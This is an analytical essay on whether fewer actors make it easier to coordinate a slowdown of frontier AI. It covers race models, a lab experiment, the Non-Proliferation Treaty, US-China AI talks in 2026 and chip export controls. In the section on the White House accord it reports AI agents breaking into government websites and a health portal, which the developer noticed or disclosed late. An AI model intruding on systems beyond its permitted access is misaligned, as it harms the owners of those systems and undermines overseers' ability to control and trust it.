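Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a numerical model of a race among a few labs, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain.

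| Labs | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs race harder when there are more of them, because each bears a smaller share of the danger that its own speed creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. With two labs, each accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole race) by at least 5 percentage points. The threshold rises to 8.3 points with three labs and 10.6 with four. Labs under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

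The figures for three labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The other rows are results that depend on those choices. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. In a variant where each lab adds a fixed hazard, each lab can slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

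In this model, leading by example also gets harder as the number of labs grows. If one of two labs slows down slightly, the other slows too. With *N* labs, the others slow only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps if it survives without winning, which is 3 times with three labs and 15 times with five. Otherwise, they speed up. A larger slowdown gets only a slightly better response. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve.

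### How people behave in a race

All this theory assumes that people respond to a race in a particular way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption with people recruited online, 340 of whom finished. They played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and always gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards.

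Players could earn at most 2.4 points in a single round, and the player in front at the end won 100. A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything, while losers kept their earnings however many unsafe choices they had made. The winner's risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The predictions registered in advance failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. A rival's unsafe move in the previous round nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just played safe would switch to unsafe play.

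The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for the player's opening move. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. There is stronger evidence that players copy a rival's unsafe choice.

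With more than two players, more people could make an unsafe move that others copy, and more could fall behind. No experiment of this kind has tested that with people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game in races of up to five players. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. But models that recalled the rules well sometimes made errors in tracking the race or calculating payoffs, so these results are weak evidence about AI players and even weaker evidence about the people who run companies.

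### Danger without an agreement

In almost all of these models the teams never negotiate, so the results measure how dangerous a race would be without an agreement, not how hard an agreement would be to reach. Gan compares the race with the outcome under a common rule, but assumes that the rule exists and binds every lab.

The table shows what each team can expect in the 2013 model if nobody knows anyone's capability, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and all the teams promise total safety.

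| Expected payoff to a team | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Everyone keeps the agreement | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| It alone cheats, in the most profitable way | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The agreement doubles each team's payoff when there are two teams and multiplies it by five when there are five, so the larger group has more reason to sign. But cheating on the agreement raises a team's payoff by only 9% with two teams, compared with 79% with five. It raises the team's chance of winning from 50% to 67% with two teams, and from 20% to 59% with five. More teams therefore make this agreement more valuable but much harder to keep. Because the race has a single winner, the other teams can't punish a cheat in a later round.

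This leaves out the difficulty of bargaining and assumes that nobody would notice the cheating in time. With good monitoring, the larger group's greater reason to sign could outweigh its greater temptation to cheat.

### Should developers merge?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But real mergers would also change how capable the remaining teams are.

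Suppose three teams have publicly known capabilities of 5.0, 4.7 and 4.0, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. A merger that reduces the number of teams to two could lower or raise that risk. If the top two merge and are no more capable together than the leader was, the gap grows to 1 and the risk disappears. If the second and third merge instead and reach 4.9 together, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

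A merger of the three American frontier developers would be the safer kind, because it would leave the nearest competitor some months behind. But the remaining race would increasingly be between the United States and China, where enmity is probably higher, and in the model the leader needs a bigger lead to be safe when enmity is high. The merger would also remove the rivalry that is easiest to manage in other ways, since one government can already bind all three companies by law.

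Among the newer models, Gan's gives each lab its own computing power, so going from three labs to two removes one lab's chips along with the lab. Its results may not apply to a merger, where the new company would keep those chips and might go faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources constant, which is closer to a real merger, and find that consolidation helps in some circumstances.

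In *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, the research group AI Impacts favours merging companies that compete with each other (horizontal integration) but not companies at different stages of production (vertical integration). It imagines one company that makes the chips, another that writes the operating systems, a third that collects data, a fourth that trains models and a fifth that fine-tunes them. None has a competitor pushing it to rush, and any of them could slow the others down if AI began to look dangerous.

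If each of the five had an independent 50% chance of being cautious, there would be about a 3% chance that none of them was. If a single company controlled everything, that chance would be 50%. AI Impacts acknowledges that none of the five could stop development completely, and that full integration would make everything depend on one actor. Part of the industry has already moved toward integration, since Google both designs its own chips and trains frontier models. AI Impacts also quotes the writer Scott Alexander's speculation that DeepMind, now part of Google, once hoped to gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, which did not happen.

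The biggest objection to merging is that it could leave one company in control of an extremely powerful technology. The race models include disasters and the developers' own gains, but not the harm from this concentration of power. A monopolist could take its time over safety, but it could also use its position against customers, competitors or elected governments, and there would be no comparable company to turn to. A merger that lowered the risk of an accident could therefore still leave everyone outside the company worse off.

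Agreements to slow down face a milder version of this objection. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported for NPR that critics thought a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate those companies' power just as many others were trying to catch up. The companies best placed to negotiate a pause would also benefit from one that kept newcomers out. A pause could still be justified, but its terms should restrict the leaders at least as much as the companies behind them.

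Some measures would weaken the race without reducing the number of companies. In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, they would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish. A common limit on the pace of research might also be easier to defend under antitrust law than a merger or an agreement on prices. Gan points out that American guidance calls for judging qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by their actual effects rather than banning them outright, though this doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless.

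Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a competitor could even improve the outcome, if the new competitor is a publicly backed project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private developers to be more careful.

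## When a few dominant actors can carry an agreement

If three companies do nearly all the work at the frontier, an agreement among them would slow that work even if a hundred small firms refused to sign. On this view, the distribution of capacity matters more than the number of actors. The best historical support is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union did much to sustain despite their rivalry, and which now has about 190 parties.

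### Counting by capacity

The effective number of actors is one divided by the sum of their squared shares. Ten equal actors have an effective number of 10, and unequal actors have a lower one. Suppose thirteen developers share the world's capacity to build frontier models. The largest three have 40%, 30% and 20%, and the other ten have 1% each. The sum of squares is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.291,

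and one divided by that is about 3.4. If each of the ten small developers split into ten smaller ones, the head count would jump from 13 to 103, but the effective number would still be about 3.4.

The effective number of actors depends on what is measured. The earlier count of notable AI models (59 American, 35 Chinese and 13 from everywhere else) gives an effective number of countries of 2.3 or 2.4, depending on how many countries produced the 13. If the United States had 11 times as much computing power as China, as Anthropic estimates it could, the effective number for those two countries would be only 1.2.

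The measure doesn't show who has to sign. A group with one developer holding half of all capacity and fifty holding 1% each has an effective number of 3.9, while a group of four equal developers has an effective number of 4. Covering 90% of capacity would take 41 signatures in the first group but only four in the second. The measure is also a poor guide to weakest-link problems, because a developer with 1% of capacity could still publish a dangerous model.

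### The smallest group that gains

In 1973, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how many people must cooperate to be better off than if nobody did, even if everyone else free rides. He called this number *k*, and the political scientist Russell Hardin developed the idea in *Collective Action* (1982). A k-group is the smallest set of members who would gain from providing a good by themselves.

Suppose an AI catastrophe threatens each of the thirteen developers with an expected loss of 20. Each developer that slows down gives up 10 and reduces the danger by a fraction equal to its share of total capacity. The members of a group therefore gain by slowing down together if they hold more than half of all capacity. The two largest developers hold 70%, so each avoids a loss of 14, gives up 10 and ends up 4 ahead. The size of the smallest group that gains, *k*, is therefore 2. If all thirteen developers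 had equal capacity, *k* would be 7.

The two developers still have to trust each other. If the one with 30% secretly carried on, it would give up nothing and still avoid a loss of 8 thanks to its partner, which is better than the net gain of 4 from keeping the agreement. If the partner found out and abandoned the agreement too, neither would gain anything. This is still a prisoner's dilemma and needs the same monitoring as any other, though each developer has only one partner to watch.

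A larger coalition would remove more of the danger but might be less stable. If the developer with 20% joined, each of the three would end up 8 ahead. But the developer with 30% could then leave and be 12 ahead, because the other two would still gain a little by continuing to slow down without it. In the pair, neither developer can count on the other to continue if it leaves, because a developer that slowed down alone would end up worse off.

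### From one hegemon to several leading states

In 1966, Olson and Richard Zeckhauser built a theory of alliances on Olson's point that large members pay the most, and found that NATO's larger members did tend to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

In the 1970s, scholars applied the idea to the world economy. Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so long and deep partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the system and the United States was unwilling to. His argument became hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order depends on one dominant state, or hegemon. In Olson's terms, the hegemon makes the world a privileged group. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, added that large actors have more reason to organise others' contributions.

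Hegemonic stability theory implies that coordination suffers when a hegemon declines. Snidal disputed this in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985). Some versions of the theory describe a benevolent leader that covers everyone's share and others a coercive leader that makes everyone contribute, but Snidal pointed out that both assume the remaining states can't act collectively. If they can, a hegemon's decline may leave the world better off and spread the benefits more fairly.

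In the earlier example of safety research, each unit costs 1 more than the last and is worth 10 to all countries combined, so a country that receives 60% of the benefit would pay for six units. Suppose that country loses its dominance, and the three largest countries now receive 30%, 25% and 20%. If they cooperate, each unit is worth 7.5 to them jointly, so they will pay for seven. If they don't, the largest will stop at three. Snidal's argument therefore implies that a few large states can replace a hegemon, but only if they cooperate.

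The G7 is an example of such cooperation. Bailin (2000), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, calls it a "group hegemon". Its members created it in the mid-1970s to replace American predominance with collective leadership, when the United States could no longer sustain the post-war monetary system. But they were military allies or close partners, so the G7 is a weak precedent for cooperation between the United States and China.

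The history of trade also gives reason for caution about this approach. By the time Gowa published *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), critics had challenged the theory's assumptions about free trade, public goods and privileged groups. For instance, a country can close its market to states that keep theirs closed, so open trade isn't a pure public good. The theory fits avoiding a global catastrophe better, because nobody can withhold that benefit from outsiders.

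### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer precedent because its two main sponsors were enemies. In 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets the first five keep their weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring any.

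The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect without every state's consent. It did so in 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it, and most others joined over the following decades. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers ran something like a cartel. Proliferation had already disrupted relations within their alliances, so both wanted to stop it, and they colluded to coerce states that refused to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or comply with it. Coercing every state would have taken too many resources, so the superpowers could enforce the treaty only because most states complied voluntarily. These states did so under a "grand bargain" in which the nuclear states promised to work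 towards disarmament and to help with civilian nuclear power. Coe and Vaynman document the collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted to holdouts and violators. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

Great powers have kept cooperating on nuclear non-proliferation since the Cold War ended. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026).

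There are other explanations for the small number of nuclear states. Many countries may never have wanted the bomb. In *Nuclear Politics*, which emphasises security threats, Debs and Monteiro (2016) quote a Brazilian navy minister: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Other countries had a powerful ally to protect them. In *Atomic assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) finds that it is easier to prevent an ally from starting a nuclear programme than to stop one already under way, and that American coercion of allies mattered less than many analysts assume. Nicholas Miller, cited in H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), gives more credit to American sanctions, which would make this a case of one dominant state, not two, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy's figure was also a warning, so we can't credit the treaty with the whole difference between 25 and nine.

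The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The other members kept to it after each of these failures, but a single actor that published an AI model could make it available to every user in the world.

The treaty also required much more of outsiders than of the superpowers, which promised eventual disarmament but went on enlarging their combined arsenals into the 1980s. A similar agreement on AI would let the United States and China keep their most powerful models while discouraging everyone else from building them. The treaty is decent evidence that two rivals could cooperate on such an agreement, but much weaker evidence about whether they would restrain themselves, which a pause at the frontier would require.

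### How long the leaders can hold back

Even leaders who are willing to slow down by themselves can do so only for as long as their joint lead lasts. If they stop completely and the followers continue at the leaders' former pace, that is the number of months by which the followers trail. If the leaders slow to a fraction *f* of their usual speed, and the followers move at a fraction *r* of that same speed, a lead of *L* months lasts

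*L*/(*r* − *f*) months.

The table applies this to some of the lag estimates given earlier, assuming that the three American frontier developers slow down and that *r* is 1.

| Lag used | Full stop | Half speed | Three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, best open-weight model, December 2026) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, best open-weight models, 2026 average) | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
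| 7 months (Epoch AI, Chinese models, average since 2023) | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 8 months (CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

In early 2025, Amodei imagined using six months of a two-year lead to make American systems safe. By these estimates, a six-month pause would use up most or all of the current lead. A modest slowdown looks more practical, since the leaders could work at three-quarter speed for one to nearly three years before anyone caught up.

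How long the leaders could stop or slow down before being caught depends heavily on the followers' pace. If the followers rely on copying the leaders' models and drop to 70% of the leaders' former pace, a seven-month lead would last 10 months if the leaders stopped completely and 35 months if they slowed to half speed. If customers and investors moved to the followers and the followers' pace rose to 125%, the leaders might be able to stop for less than six months. The leaders' unreleased models may also be further ahead than their public ones, which would give them more time.

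The leaders are not exactly level either. If one of them is two months behind the other two when they all stop, the followers will catch up with it two months sooner, so it will probably want to leave the agreement first.

An American law could bind domestic followers such as xAI, Meta and Amazon, but not the Chinese labs. If China joined, the closest competitor outside the agreement would be a company in a third country. The two governments could then probably hold back for longer, but it's hard to say how much longer, because most published estimates of the gap compare American models with Chinese ones or closed models with open ones.

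### Washington and Beijing as a core

The United States and China are therefore the obvious core of any long slowdown, and in September 2026 they began to discuss the risks. In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion there the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

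During Xi's visit a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Beijing calls the dialogue the AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

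In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to the outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

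Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The title of EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) sums up their positions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) doesn't explain what the guardrails are. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

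Two rivals reached all of this in about two months, which is very fast compared with a forum of 193 members. But none of it requires either country to train models more slowly or give up an advantage. Neither country gives up much by running an alert system, and both benefit from it if a model escapes, so the situation resembles the assurance game more than the prisoner's dilemma. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du recommend this kind of narrow cooperation in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), published by the University of Technology Sydney. They argue that both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains, and can do so without trusting each other or slowing down.

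An agreement that requires governments to give up little could still make a more demanding one more likely later. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), expected little from the September summit but thought that talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination as the dangers become more apparent. That seems reasonable, because governments with a working channel can react to a bad incident faster than those that first have to create a channel. So far this is only a hope, and the channel won't build much confidence until governments have used it.

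### The White House commitment

The American companies are an even smaller core. On 29 September 2026, Trump and several executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the industry signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They included leaders of all three frontier developers, two companies close behind and the main designer of AI chips.

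The accord asks each company to take four voluntary steps: adopt "robust internal controls", assign a team to prevent its systems from unintentionally breaking into others, hire an "independent external auditor", and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The text leaves open whether the steps will later become law.

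None of the steps limits how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The number of parties is hard to blame for the weak terms, since only six companies had to agree and all were willing to sign. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to stifle AI's growth.

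The White House accord also does little to help the companies trust one another. The mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed could tell each developer whether the others were complying, but under the accord each company's auditor reports to that company's own board. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the reports. A company that would slow down if its rivals did the same therefore doesn't learn from the audits whether they are slowing down.

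Self-reporting has already failed in ways that matter for the talks with China. According to Görgen, OpenAI didn't notice when its agents gained access to websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and outside researchers found the intrusions. The company learned in August that an agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that an American lab has missed or kept to itself, so the channel between the two governments depends on how well the companies report.

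Companies sometimes hold back without an agreement. The day before the signing, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". A leading company can do that for a few weeks, but it would want to know what its rivals were doing before holding back for longer.

### Able to act but unwilling

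Olson's condition for when a member will provide a good depends on that member's share of the benefit, but the effective number measures shares of capacity. The two roughly matched in NATO, where the largest economies also had the most to protect, but they don't match in AI. A global catastrophe would hurt a country with no AI industry as badly as it would hurt the United States, but it is mostly the leaders who would lose revenue and military advantage by slowing down.

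In the example with thirteen developers, suppose that slowing down costs the three largest 16, 12 and 8 instead of 10 each. If only the two largest slow down, each still avoids a loss of 14, but that no longer covers the largest developer's cost, so *k* rises from 2 to 3. If all three take part, the largest ends up only 2 ahead and the third-largest 10 ahead, so the developer whose restraint matters most has the least reason to agree.

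A country that expects to win a race sees little benefit in calling it off. Trump gave this reason when explaining why there was little need to cooperate with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." If the US lead shrank, Washington might become more interested in a deal, but it would also have less time to slow down alone before China caught up.

Dominant actors may also want a version of the good that suits themselves. The nuclear powers kept their weapons, which is one reason India gave for refusing to join their treaty. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose tasks would include deciding how companies report incidents. The companies know the technology best, but they have an interest in rules that are easy for them to meet and hard for newcomers.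 Governments outside the talks likewise complain that a deal between Washington and Beijing would suit those two. If Coe and Vaynman are right that enforcement is feasible only when most states comply voluntarily, dominant actors that ignore these complaints would have to coerce more of the outsiders, and might not be able to.

Finally, two rivals can deadlock as easily as twenty parties. If twenty parties each have a 90% chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all of them will accept it is 12%. If two governments each have a 30% chance, it is 9%. The United States and China may well be that reluctant to accept real limits. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. In September, when Amodei called for a slowdown that would include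 cooperation with China but keep chip controls, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. Excluding smaller countries would not settle that dispute, and with only two parties, neither can form a majority against the other.

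## How control of scarce inputs shortens the list of necessary parties

An agreement on AI doesn't need every developer's signature if the governments that control a scarce input will withhold it from those who ignore the terms. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, for example, a company in a third country could overtake them only if somebody sold it enough chips. An input that AI development needs and very few suppliers control is called a chokepoint. Where one exists, the number of developers matters less than the number of governments with authority over the suppliers.

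### Watching flows and cutting them off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments get this kind of power. Businesses tend to route their dealings through a few central firms, either because large networks are cheaper to run or because everyone else already uses those firms. Banks around the world, for example, send each other payment messages through a single organisation, SWIFT. Firms build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to coerce others.

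Such a government can collect the information that passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could watch everybody else. The government can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including firms with no American presence. The penalties hurt because the United States is so important to the global financial network.

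An AI agreement needs ways to detect and punish violations. Chip suppliers know who is buying in bulk, and cloud companies know how much computing each customer uses, so their governments can spot a large undeclared training run. Those governments can also punish a violator by cutting off its chips and cloud computing, without relying on the other developers.

A state with legal authority over a hub also needs domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman find that the United States can make internet companies hand over information, but lacks the institutions to make them cut off other states. In financial messaging it can do both, as long as its allies agree. Export licensing gives it both powers over AI chips, since an application identifies the buyer and a refusal stops the sale, but the United States doesn't control every step in making a chip.

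### The chip supply chain in 2026

The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Chipmakers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, use these machines to produce chips that American companies have designed. The chips also need very fast memory. Data-centre operators buy the finished chips and rent out their computing power.

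| Step | Main suppliers | Their governments | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Can't make the machines or legally buy them |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Makes AI chips inefficiently on older machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Can't make it at scale |
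| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei is the main rival |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and many smaller hosts | United States, plus every country with large data centres | Has its own clouds and has also rented American chips abroad |

Japan makes other essential chipmaking equipment, which brings the total to five governments for everything above the cloud.

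Within a single step of the supply chain, restraint is a weakest-link good, because one supplier that keeps selling undoes the restraint of the others. But restricting one step is enough, since nobody can train a frontier model on chips that no factory has made. Suppose each government has an independent 80% chance of enforcing a restriction. A restriction on lithography needs one government, so it works 80% of the time. A restriction on memory needs two, so it works 64% of the time. The chance that at least one of them works is 93%. An agreement that needed fifteen developers to sign, each with an independent 80% chance of signing, would succeed 3.5% of the time.

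Controls on the supply-chain steps with the fewest suppliers also take the longest to have an effect. A developer that loses its cloud account loses that computing power at once. If it owns its chips and can't buy more, it keeps what it has and falls behind only as others expand. If its country can't buy lithography machines, existing factories keep making chips for years. A government that wants to punish a breach within weeks therefore has to work through cloud services, where there are the most companies and countries to police.

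In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American-owned buyers in those five countries can qualify for an exemption, but the seller has to report the transaction, so the US government can still monitor exempt sales.

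Chokepoints would do most to shorten the list of necessary parties if the United States and China had already made a deal. A developer in France or India that hoped to overtake them would need chips from American designers or from Huawei. Both governments would have a reason to block those sales, and they could do so without the consent of the developer or its government.

Without such a deal, the United States and its allies can slow Chinese developers but can't stop them from skipping safety tests or publishing a dangerous model. If controls cut the followers' speed by half and the leaders stopped, a seven-month lead would last fourteen months instead of seven. If the leaders only slowed to half speed under the same controls, they would keep their lead indefinitely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a similar hawkish case, in which the United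 States can pace itself only if China slows down in parallel.

### Binding a developer at home

Washington has also used export controls on an American developer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes the measure as a restriction on foreign access and a sign that export controls are spreading from chips and cloud services to AI systems. A company with customers and staff from many countries can't easily keep a model away from every foreigner, so a ban on foreign access can force it to withdraw the model entirely. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this and later government interventions as licensing in practice.

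The scarce input here was the model, not the chips, but the legal tool was similar. The US government needed neither a new statute nor the consent of other developers. That matters for any deal with China, whose government would want to know that the US government could make American companies comply.

However, the episode lasted only 19 days and concerned access to finished models. A company can keep training a model that it isn't allowed to release, so pausing frontier development would require other powers, perhaps including limits on the computing power a developer may use. The action also shows that Washington can restrain a company when it wants to, which is different from committing to do so in future.

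### What wears a chokepoint down

A threat to cut off supplies gives the customer a reason to find another source. Suppose it would cost a country 10 to build its own supply, and a cut-off would cost it 50. Building pays if the country thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20%. A supplier that has never refused a sale may keep its customers dependent for decades, while frequent threats push customers' estimates of that chance above the 20% threshold. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the American controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

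Despite that drive, two estimates of Huawei's output indicate that Chinese chips could not replace American ones soon. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. The 4% figure that Anthropic cites compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, which may explain part of the difference.

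Forecasts for 2030 are much less certain. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. In one, Trump makes deals that let Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces strict controls, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

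| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves a larger gap in every case, but by 2030 its effect depends mostly on how fast China learns to make its own chips. If the controls speed up that learning, as the earlier ones apparently did, the 17-fold gap is the less likely result. An agreement that relied on this chokepoint would therefore work for a few years and then need other means of enforcement.

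The holders also want to sell. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, summarise the administration's case that sales would raise American chipmakers' market share while preserving the US lead in hardware. The government also has a financial stake, because any sales would carry a 25% export tax, according to The Washington Times' *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China to American chips*. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* calls this approach "auctioning access to the highest bidder".

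A respectable argument for selling is that the threat of a cut-off only works on a customer that already buys. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. But selling to China creates leverage only if China becomes dependent, and it seems unwilling to. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China's internet regulator had repeatedly told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, and by May 2026 no H200 sales had gone through.

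Commercial pressure can weaken enforcement even when the rules are strict. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control bureau. The department did not restrict Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, after the story became public. A common auditor for developers would face the same kind of lobbying but, unlike the department, wouldn't also be responsible for promoting chip sales.

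Chip controls do little about models that are already public, because running a published model takes far less computing power than training a new one. For three years, Chinese developers have given away their most capable models. Hsu writes in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* that Chinese authorities have reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to their models. If they go ahead, Beijing's policy would limit future releases more directly than any American control on chips, though the models already released would remain available.

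### Trading throttling for pacing

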